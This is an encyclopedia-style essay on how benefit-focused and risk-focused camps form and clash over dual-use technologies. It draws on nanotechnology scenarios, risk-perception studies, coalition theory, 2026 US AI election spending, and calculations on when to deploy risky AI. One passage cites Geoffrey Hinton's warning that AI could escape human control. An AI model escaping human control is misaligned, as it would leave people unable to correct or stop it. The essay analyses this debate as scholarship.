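# Benefit-focused and risk-focused camps in the governance of powerful dual-use technologies

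## The two camps and what is lost when they split

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. In export control, where the term is most established, the two ends are civilian and military. The European Union's rules, as officially summarised on EUR-Lex, apply the term to any item, including software, that has both kinds of use. *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government page on Guichet.lu, gives the example of a natural strain of the Ebola virus, which a laboratory needs to develop a vaccine and an attacker could try to spread. American rules on pathogen research are broader. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, they cover research that might affect public health, farming, the environment or national security. The wider sense suits governance better because a careless laboratory or a lone criminal can do great damage without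 military involvement.

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The steam engine is the usual example, including in *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024). In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of the term as applied to AI and found all of them ambiguous. Two refer to the industrial revolution, but neither specifies what would count as comparable to it.

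Expectations for AI are nevertheless high. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median member of one expert panel predicted that AI would rank by 2040 as a "technology of the century", though such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their own field. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, finds that many such researchers expect AI to surpass every earlier technological revolution. Of the 25 interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

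### Who belongs to which camp

Benefit-focused actors are people and organisations whose priority is to obtain a technology's benefits soon. Risk-focused actors give priority to preventing its harms, especially catastrophic ones. In the American argument over AI in September 2026, The New York Times, in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, placed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who want to speed up AI development. Risk-focused people include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who has warned in recent years that AI could escape human control.

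Dividing the debate into two camps is a simplification. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists half a dozen factions and rejects the picture of two opposing sides, while Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, uses three: accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Within the risk-focused camp, people who work on dangers from advanced AI also quarrel with people who work on harms already occurring. The labels "benefit-focused" and "risk-focused" are still useful if they describe what someone puts first, since few people care only about benefits or only about risks.

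Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, clearly belongs to both camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls his father, who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The same essay calls on the industry to slow down. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reports that he has been accused of hypocrisy for warning about the technology while his company sells it.

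Mixed views are common among AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About a third of all respondents (68% × 48%) were therefore optimists who saw a substantial risk of catastrophe. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

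Those answers are three years old, but newer polls of the public show the same thing. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness across 32 countries, often in the same people. Americans lean further towards worry. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. But very few Americans want to stop AI altogether, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They would rather slow it down, and most also expect it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. General feelings about AI are weak evidence of support for any particular law, but they suggest that the organised camps are more sharply divided than the people they hope to persuade.

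### Four stories about nanotechnology

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Eric Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, is an early and unusually explicit statement of the problem. It describes molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical form of nanotechnology in which tiny machines called "assemblers" would build products by placing molecules one after another. Assemblers could also build better assemblers, so costs would fall and output would rise quickly. The authors hoped for clean industry, cheap goods and much better medicine, but they also thought the technology could yield weapons as devastating as a nuclear war. Stewart Brand summed up the problem in the foreword by asking, "How do you have a careful carnival?"

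Chapter 13, which the Foresight Institute keeps online, sketches four possible futures. Each starts from a conventional forecast of the time, in which technology changes little for decades, and then adds the first primitive assemblers.

In the opening story, almost everyone is delighted with the new technology. Environmentalists want to replace dirty industry, manufacturers want higher productivity, health advocates want cures and poor people want a share of the new wealth. There is no organised opposition, and after a peaceful decade many people have forgotten that not everyone means well. Laboratories and hobby shops around the world race ahead, with no restrictions on who takes part, and turn out large numbers of products and military equipment. Then a military research group builds a machine that copies itself and consumes everything, and everybody dies. The authors call this story absurd,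 partly because warnings were already in print.

The next scenario is the reverse. Environmentalists see the technology only as a greater human capacity for harm, and arms control groups present it as almost purely military. Industries and unions threatened by it join them, and legislatures pass laws to suppress it. But researchers have already published how to build a primitive assembler, and no government can be sure that its rivals have stopped. Governments therefore set up secret programmes, and extremists start underground projects. The laws end only open research, which outsiders could have watched. After some quiet years, destruction comes from a source beyond democratic control.

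The rest of the story is about rivalry between nations. An isolated and defensive Japan builds the first molecular manipulator in a government laboratory, without foreign researchers, and keeps the methods secret. A French laboratory follows and guards its own methods to protect European competitiveness. The United States joins a year later with Defense Department money. None of these powers is especially hostile, but their strategists keep finding ways for whichever country leads to strike first and safely. Defences look possible in principle, but not in time. Advanced nanotechnology arrives as a set of weapons. The story breaks off in mid-sentence, before it is clear whether negotiations or development will finish first.

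In the last story, trade and research already bind the industrial democracies together when the assemblers appear. Scientists publish openly, and the classified military programmes fall behind because secrecy slows them. Some people propose stopping the technology but never find a credible way to do it. The democracies share the technology freely among themselves and keep it from dictatorships by tightening the export controls they used during the Cold War. Joint research also lets the partners inspect one another's work. Loud arguments continue, but governments still make the necessary decisions, and health, wealth and the natural environment all improve.

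Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit conclude from these stories that the world needs broad international cooperation and regulation. They think this is the best way to avoid an arms race between countries. They also expect it to do more than any other policy to prevent domestic polarization between people who want to solve old problems and people who want to avoid new ones.

### What the stories can and cannot support

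Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit state that their scenarios are not predictions. The scenarios are not tests either, because the writer of a scenario chooses its ending. The success story also starts in a friendlier world than the arms race story, with cooperation already under way, so its happy ending owes as much to that starting point as to any policy. *Nano Tomorrows*, a later set of scenarios from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, sensibly warns that a response that looks robust in one scenario may be dangerous in another. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit never try their preferred policy in the suspicious world of the arms race story, where it would be hardest to carry out and most needed. They also leave out a temporary halt agreed among several governments.

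The missing test has still not taken place. The authors imagined assemblers in perhaps ten to twenty years, but nobody built one in that time. Opinion polarized anyway, and a pamphlet from Nanologue, a European project, later described nanotechnology as "polarising views" and inspiring visions of transformation or catastrophe.

In the chapter before the stories, though, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit make a real argument about what a partly successful ban would do. A moderately successful ban would push research out of public universities into corporate and military laboratories. A more successful one would push it out of companies too, into secret programmes. An astonishingly successful one would close most of those programmes and leave the work to the most repressive states. Each step removes the developers the public can watch best, so on this reasoning a ban makes things worse until it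 is total. A total ban would have to reach every country and eventually every suburban garage.

This depends on how easily people can do the work in secret. The authors cite nuclear weapons, which spread from one country to two in 49 months and to three more in the following fifteen years. But they count at least seven countries by 1991, with two more close behind, so the spread slowed considerably after the first two decades. Some restraint therefore seems possible when a technology needs rare materials and large plants. The authors reply that chemistry needs neither, and note that a high school student had already built a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, for a science fair. Other technologies may be easier or harder to develop in secret.

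### Capture and deadlock

A split between the camps can make governance fail in two ways. One camp may capture it, so that the rules serve its aim and neglect the other's. Or the camps may deadlock, because each is strong enough to block the other but too weak to decide anything.

Capture can go in either direction. Nobody is left to insist on precautions in the story of universal enthusiasm, or to defend open research in the story of suppression. The authors expected both pressures in real life, with frightened people pressing for "crude and oppressive regulations" and companies trying to escape regulation entirely. They warned that people would learn to break rules that were too tight for ordinary work. The law professor Glenn Reynolds later used the heading "Overregulation Produces Underregulation" in his writing on nanotechnology policy.

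People in the AI debate now accuse one another of capture, usually in the older sense of an industry that writes its own rules. In July 2026, one open letter asked for wider adoption of AI models that anyone can download and modify, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. Another, from employees of leading AI companies, drew more than 1,300 signatures and asked the US government to support an international slowdown at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) objects that the slowdown could make a small circle of companies indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them. According to The Standard, accelerationists make a similar complaint from the opposite side, accusing those who warn of doom of being a front for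 companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Even false accusations can do harm, because a camp that believes the rules are rigged has little reason to obey them.

The effect of a deadlock between the camps depends on the law's default. Where the law permits whatever it does not forbid, deadlock favours whoever is already building. If developers need permission first, it stops the work, and patients who might have benefited go without. American AI policy in September 2026 was closer to the permissive case. The New York Times judged that "no camp has triumphed and the technology continues to advance". The arms race story describes a similar danger, in which states are still negotiating while their laboratories develop the weapons.

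### A reason to stay

Either camp can leave an arrangement it dislikes. A company can lobby for repeal or move its laboratory abroad, and a worried researcher can resign and campaign from outside. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, when he left Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Texas Public Radio reported. To last, an arrangement therefore has to offer each camp something it would lose by leaving.

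Whether such an offer exists depends on the kind of risk. If a technology carries fixed odds of disaster, the only choice is whether to build it, and one camp's gain is the other's loss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of fixed odds and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI. To the extent that he is right, some measures can remove much of the danger while giving up few of the benefits, and both camps have something to bargain over. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit were counting on the same thing. In their afterword, they imagine interest groups that have each worked out policies to advance their own aims without wrecking anyone else's, and that discover "a large core of agreement" in the process. They hoped for this in a well-prepared future and said it would take years of work.

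They did sketch one concrete bargain. Researchers would be free to build anything, even something deliberately dangerous, inside a microscopic sealed laboratory from which only information could leave. Outside it, people could make only products that had passed inspection, but could make them cheaply and in quantity. Enthusiasts would get freedom to experiment and abundant goods, and the cautious would get strict control over what enters the world. The weakness is that the design of a weapon could leave the laboratory as easily as the design of a medicine. Sealing the laboratory would therefore protect much less against a technology that consists largely of information, such as an AI model or a genetic sequence.

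People have proposed or tried seven broad designs with the same purpose, some of them decades before 1991:

- A legislature can give one agency a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote a technology and to protect the public from it, or divide the two jobs between agencies, a choice that also arises in US nanotechnology law.
- Countries that have a technology can offer others its peaceful benefits in return for restraint, and use safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, to check that civilian material does not go into weapons.
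- Regulators can let research proceed under containment levels, which are sets of laboratory precautions matched to the estimated hazard, and keep a moratorium, or halt, for work that nobody yet knows how to do safely.
- Funders and governments can practise differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.
- Groups with different reasons for concern can settle on the same measures and leave the reasons alone, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named an incompletely theorized agreement.
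- The US Congress can offer AI companies preemption, a federal law that overrides the differing laws of the states, in exchange for safety duties that apply nationwide.
- Governments can put safety and economic opportunity on the agenda of the same international meetings, so that countries which come for one must also discuss the other.

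## How people and organisations sort into camps

A technology can be both useful and dangerous, or neither, but people lean heavily towards seeing it either as useful and fairly safe or as dangerous and not worth much. This habit starts to divide them before anyone has organised a campaign.

### Risky, so not much use

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people tended to rate activities they considered high in risk as low in benefit, and that this pattern went along with how much they approved of the activity overall. By contrast, actual risk and benefit probably go together among the activities a society tolerates. Very useful activities may be safe or dangerous, but people usually ban or give up those that are both dangerous and useless, so the riskier activities that remain should be somewhat more useful on average.

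Ratings of risk and benefit may diverge without any bias. A person asked how risky X-rays are may report the balance of dangers and benefits, which would drive the two ratings apart. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed instead that people derive both judgments from a general feeling of liking or dislike. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic and tested it in two experiments.

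In the time-pressure experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. Hurried people have less time to weigh pros and cons, so they should rely more on feeling. After the researchers excluded two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other. (A value of −1 would mean that the ratings always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05, one-tailed test). The results were clearer when the researchers compared different students' ratings of the same item. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19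 of the 23 items.

In the other experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 Oregon undergraduates (219 elsewhere in the paper) to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each text described only the technology's risk or only its benefit, as either high or low. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described a good safety record and close federal supervision. It lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended. The average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text described no benefits.

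Individual results varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the target rating in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicted in 45% of trials, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, and the main result held. Reading that a technology was very risky lowered its benefit rating by about one point out of ten, and reading that it was safe raised that rating by about 0.7. Reading about large benefits lowered the risk rating by about 0.6, but reading that a technology had little benefit did not raise its risk rating. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may know that useless technologies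 are seldom very risky, or that news about danger stirs stronger feelings.

Neither team repeated the time-pressure experiment or showed that feelings connected the two ratings. Participants may just have taken "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

This asymmetry matters to campaigners, whatever its cause. A warning about danger also makes a technology look less useful, so it helps risk-focused actors in two ways. Reassurance about safety similarly helps benefit-focused actors by making the technology look both safer and more useful. Claims that the technology is overrated hurt them less, because such claims may reduce people's interest without making them more afraid.

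The correlation of −0.45 is moderate, though, and one rating accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Many people can therefore depart from the pattern, including the AI researchers and members of the public who expect both great benefits and serious dangers.

### The same facts, two conclusions

People's likes and dislikes may come partly from their idea of a good society. The law professor Dan Kahan and several colleagues used the term "cultural cognition" for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. Someone who admires free enterprise has a motive to doubt that an industry is dangerous, because the danger would justify restricting it. People who blame business for inequality find it easy to believe that business also pollutes rivers.

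Nanotechnology made a good test because most Americans knew almost nothing about it. Polls had found that the few who knew about it mostly approved, and some commentators concluded that support would grow as the public learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested that idea on 1,862 Americans from an online panel in December 2006. *Nature Nanotechnology* published the study in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*.

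About 1,500 participants read only a neutral description of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read one paragraph about its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one about its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater). A questionnaire had already placed them on two dimensions: whether they preferred social hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first.

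The extra information barely changed the overall mean, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it, but its effect varied with people's values. Among hierarchical individualists, who accept social ranks and dislike interference with markets, the mean was 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. Among egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective responsibility, it was 2.73 without the information and 2.57 with it. The two groups were therefore further apart with the information than without it.

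Kahan and colleagues call this polarization, a strong word for an effect this size. The two shifts add up to about a third of a point on a scale three points wide. Both informed groups stayed above the midpoint of 2.5, so even the more worried one leaned slightly towards benefits on average. Values may not fully explain the effect either. The mean for Black participants was 0.3 points lower with the information, a larger difference than in any worldview group, while Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly.

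The study explains more convincingly why informed people liked nanotechnology. Of those who knew something about it, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the informed were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. A more plausible explanation is that some people, individualists among them, are more curious about new technology and less easily alarmed. An advocate who assumes that opponents would change their minds if they knew more is probably making the same mistake as the pollsters.

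*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes later experiments in which the same team looked for ways to bring people together. In one, participants read arguments from invented policy experts. They tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When people with each set of values saw experts like themselves on both sides, their opinions converged.

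The researchers also looked for an application of nanotechnology that everyone might like. Consumer goods pleased individualists and bothered egalitarians, while pollution monitoring had the reverse effect. The researchers then tried to please both groups with a message about companies making money by cleaning up the environment, but it failed. Messages about using nanotechnology against arsenic in groundwater or biological attacks even made nanotechnology seem more dangerous, apparently because anxiety about those threats spread to the technology meant to counter them.

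Kahan and Rejeski thought these results were too artificial to use directly as a communication strategy and asked for field experiments with real experts. The result about experts is still useful for choosing the members of a commission. If the safety advocates all come from one political side and the enthusiasts all come from the other, the public has an easy reason to ignore half of the members.

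### What the experts say they disagree about

People who have argued about AI for years can be expected to have better reasons for their opinions than survey participants who have just heard of nanotechnology. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined those reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where scientists, executives and writers talk at length about technology. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two human coders validated the results for thirty speakers.

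The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs about whether AI threatens human existence, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was only 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships, so many supposed opponents on those topics could accept each other's conclusions without contradicting themselves.

People arguing about extinction and jobs disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks people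 may not get a chance to try again.

Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted the measurements but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner counts as real human connection.

These findings may be compatible with cultural cognition, even though that theory gives values a large role. Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people give, whereas cultural cognition is about why people find some reasons more believable than others. A person's dislike of regulation could make a hopeful forecast attractive without coming up in an interview. The findings may also understate the role of values, because speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unspoken, so the language models had to infer them, and guests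 on a science show may prefer technical arguments to moral ones.

If both accounts are right, evidence can in principle settle much of the dispute over AI risk, but people will interpret that evidence according to their values. Koçak and colleagues note that in an earlier project, experts from opposing sides held discussions for months and reached little agreement. It might help if the camps agreed in advance on what would count as a warning sign.

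### From opinions to coalitions

A shared opinion has little effect on the law until people organise around it. The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more, and later worked on it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. An advocacy coalition is a group of people and organisations that share policy beliefs and coordinate over years to turn them into policy. Its members can include officials, journalists and scientists as well as lobbyists.

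The framework sorts beliefs into three layers. "Deep core" beliefs are general convictions about human nature and about values such as liberty and equality, and people rarely give them up. "Policy core" beliefs apply those convictions to one field, such as, in AI, the belief that governments, not companies, should decide how fast the most capable models develop. These beliefs hold a coalition together, and they change slowly, often only after a shock such as an accident or a change of government. "Secondary" beliefs concern details, such as how large a model must be before its developer has to report it, and people revise them most readily.

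Compromise is therefore easiest on details. The two sides may agree on a reporting threshold, but a bargain that requires one of them to admit it was wrong about the role of government will probably fail. Sabatier considered policy brokers important. These are people such as legislators, senior officials or mediators who care more about containing the conflict than about either side's programme. Coalitions are more willing to listen to a broker when both find the deadlock intolerable.

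Mistrust makes the broker's job harder. In a 1987 study of disputes over environmental policy at Lake Tahoe, Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin described the "devil shift", in which people in a long conflict tend to see their opponents as more hostile and more powerful than they are. One explanation is that people remember defeats longer than victories, so each side remembers a history of losing. A concession then looks like surrender to a strong and malicious enemy, and raising more money and fighting on seems safer.

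Maya Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) applied the framework to American AI policy under President Biden and identified two coalitions. "Innovation regulationists" wanted minimal rules and "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter ones. The innovation regulationists had more success, and the researchers offer this as an explanation for the shortage of binding federal rules. This division matches the benefit-focused and risk-focused camps fairly well. Its weakness is that it puts everyone who wants stricter rules into one coalition, although the AI safety and AI ethics communities have often fought each other.

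The devil shift fits some of the evidence. It would lead each camp to suspect the other of having captured the government, and people in both camps do voice that suspicion. But such suspicions can also be correct, so a proper test would compare people's estimates of their opponents' power with an independent measure of that power.

In an essay published well before the 2026 midterm elections, the policy writer Anton Leicht described overconfidence in both camps. Some members of the "tech right", the technology investors and founders allied with President Trump, saw no reason to compromise because they thought they had all the leverage, while some safety advocates were waiting for the tech right to collapse. The devil shift does not explain this behaviour, because it should have made both groups overestimate their opponents.

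Leicht was also puzzled that David Sacks, then the tech right's leading figure in the White House, kept attacking AI safety advocates, who liked technology more than most of its other critics did. People who wanted to protect jobs from AI might have seemed a more natural target. Leicht argued that they had powerful friends in the Republican Party and safety advocates did not, so attacking safety advocates carried no political risk. If Leicht is right, some of the hostility between the camps is tactical, and better information about the other side would not remove it.

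### Moral and commercial allies

Coalitions need money as well as beliefs, and the people who supply it may have motives of their own. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with the story of the "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week. Even if the two groups never met, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help those politicians.

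Yandle's idea also suggests what form a rule will take, since the moral party cares most that a rule exists, while the commercial party looks closely at how it works. Emission limits that apply only to new factories, for example, can satisfy environmentalists while protecting the owners of old factories from competition.

In AI politics, moral concerns and financial interests can favour the same side. Anthropic supplied half of the money that the pro-regulation group Public First Action had raised before the 2026 election, according to Scripps News. People at Anthropic may sincerely fear advanced AI, and the company may also expect to cope with new rules more easily than smaller rivals. On the other side, investors in AI profit from light rules, and patients hoping for a cure give them a moral case against regulation. Some alliances do not fit this pattern well, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration,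 whose supporters came together from very different political traditions.

A donation cannot show which motive came first, and in an AI company the moral and commercial parties may be the same people. Yandle's idea is also too easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any successful law has some supporters who act on principle and others who stand to profit. The text of a law is better evidence. Exemptions or thresholds that suit the companies that funded the campaign but do little for safety support the bootlegger explanation. Conviction is the more likely explanation if a company backs a rule that will cost it more than its competitors.

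### How AI became a party issue

American politicians in both parties at first widely supported action on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state politics between 2019 and 2022, when legislatures introduced nearly 150 bills related to AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed four debates over laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that support extended even to kinds of regulation that might have divided the parties.

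Their explanation is that AI had no settled place in politics and neither party had told its members what to think about it. Bill sponsors could therefore choose a policy area where the politics were friendly, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A rule about AI in disaster planning provokes less conflict than one about AI in criminal justice, where Republicans and Democrats already disagree.

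Partisan conflict had four possible triggers. The first was where the bill belonged. The second was how the problem was defined, since the same software can be seen as a cure for human inefficiency or as a source of bias. The third was the form of regulation, because parties that can agree on further study may divide over binding duties. The fourth was who delivered the message, as academics were credible to both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives were more likely to put one of them off.

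Over time the triggers occurred: AI became attached to issues that each party already regarded as its own, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures had to decide on stronger ones. This fits the advocacy coalition framework, which predicts loose, changeable alliances in a new field and firmer ones later. The early deals also give some support to Yandle's idea, because industries that AI was disrupting helped make them possible, giving sponsors commercial allies as well as credible experts.

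The evidence is better for the early cooperation than for its decline, because the survey and the debates both end in 2022. Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, though the sample resembled legislators in general except that Republicans were slightly overrepresented. All four debates ended in a law, so bills that died in a partisan fight are missing.

The early consensus may also have depended on a shared preference for benefits, since two parties can agree on AI more easily when neither considers what it would give up to prevent a disaster. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 published reports by state AI committees and found that the committees stressed benefits more than risks. The committees called for balance, but their discussion of risks was often brief and vague.

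In 2026 the camps still did not divide exactly along party lines. The main political funds on each side of the debate over stricter AI rules supported both Democrats and Republicans.

### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wanted light federal regulation, and its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic and AI safety advocates, supported candidates who wanted stricter oversight.

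Both networks favoured the development of AI and drew most of their money from the technology industry, as NDTV Profit noted in a syndicated report after the November vote. They disagreed about how to govern AI. Neither represented voters who wanted less AI, such as those who backed the restrictions on data centres that passed in 43 cities.

Scripps News reported the table's fundraising figures before the election, and NDTV Profit reported the other figures soon after it, when two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

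| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Reports of the networks' size differ because they count different things. Leicht's early account describes Leading the Future as a $100 million fund, Scripps News reports that it had $125 million, and NDTV Profit reports that it announced commitments of $140 million. Committed money may never be paid. Brockman gave $25 million, then cancelled a second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees protested. The network that raised more money also spent less in the end.

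The most expensive single contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June, which Alex Bores, a state legislator and the architect of New York's AI law, lost. Leading the Future opposed him, mostly through an affiliate called Think Big, to which Scripps News attributes the spending. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, equal to almost a quarter of its midterm total.

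His defeat may have warned other legislators that writing an AI law is politically dangerous, but it also roused safety advocates to organise. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group in October. In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two other major state AI laws, both won election to the House with help from Public First.

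Of the candidates Leading the Future supported, 85% won, compared with 59% for Public First. These rates are very weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future spent money on many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its help. Public First concentrated more money on fewer candidates, a riskier strategy that might change more outcomes. To estimate the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare close races that were otherwise alike.

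Winning candidates may also disappoint the donors who paid for their advertisements. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida. He then supported state AI regulation, which the group's donors wanted federal law to override.

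Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $166 million in the same election. Leicht had doubted that the method would work for AI. He argued that politicians lose nothing by giving the cryptocurrency industry what it wants, because few voters care about cryptocurrency. Many more care about AI, in his view, so a candidate can gain votes by becoming the AI industry's target.

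In exit polls, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. This makes supporting the industry politically riskier, though it does not show that AI decided how people voted. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money.

The networks also had different tasks. Public First needed new laws, which have to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future could achieve a lot by blocking or weakening those laws, and a few grateful members in key positions may be enough to do that. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded the other side that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

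## How much risk a faster benefit is worth

Two people can agree on what a technology will do, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and how quickly research is making it safer, and still disagree about when to release it. One may count only people now alive while the other also counts future generations. Or one may be poor and more willing to take risks for a better life than the other, who is already comfortable.

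### A year's delay, counted twice

A rough calculation, not taken from a published model, illustrates how large this disagreement can be. It assumes a technology that would end nearly all deaths if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts current deaths at about 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. For those eight billion, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

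Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk to 4.5%. Among eight billion people, that reduction saves 40 million expected lives, but the delay loses 62 million, so people now alive do better if the technology arrives at once. If the risk started at 20%, the first year of research would save 160 million expected lives, and waiting would be better. The break-even point is a starting risk between 7% and 8%.

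Suppose the calculation also counts future generations, and that 80 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, ten thousand for each person alive today. The delay still leads to 62 million deaths, but lowering the risk from 5% to 4.5% now saves 400 billion lives. Waiting remains the better choice until another year of research lowers the risk by less than one in a million. That takes about eighty years, by which time almost everyone alive at the start has died.

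Eighty years is too long to wait if other dangers threaten civilisation in the meantime and the technology would have removed them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed such background dangers against the risk of launching advanced AI. In that model, waiting is worthwhile only while the yearly gain in safety exceeds the yearly background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers had a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation each year, the eighty-year wait in the example would shrink to about fifteen years, which is still long for a seventy-year-old.

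### Bostrom on future people

Bostrom first argued for caution on behalf of future people, and later for relative speed on behalf of people alive today. The cautious argument, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling them would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives.

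Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than speed, even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Raising the chance of ever settling the stars by one percentage point is worth about 1% of those billions of years, so he judged it worth a delay of over ten million years.

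A critic can reply that people who never exist lose nothing, and that numbers this large would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny change in the odds. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom recalls his unease about a later version of the argument, in which Bostrom valued cutting risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. Haggstrom did not want politicians to take such a calculation literally. Bostrom had partly anticipated the criticism in 2003, arguing that the conclusion holds even if only a significant part of what matters adds up across people, and that it can also hold with some discounting of the future.

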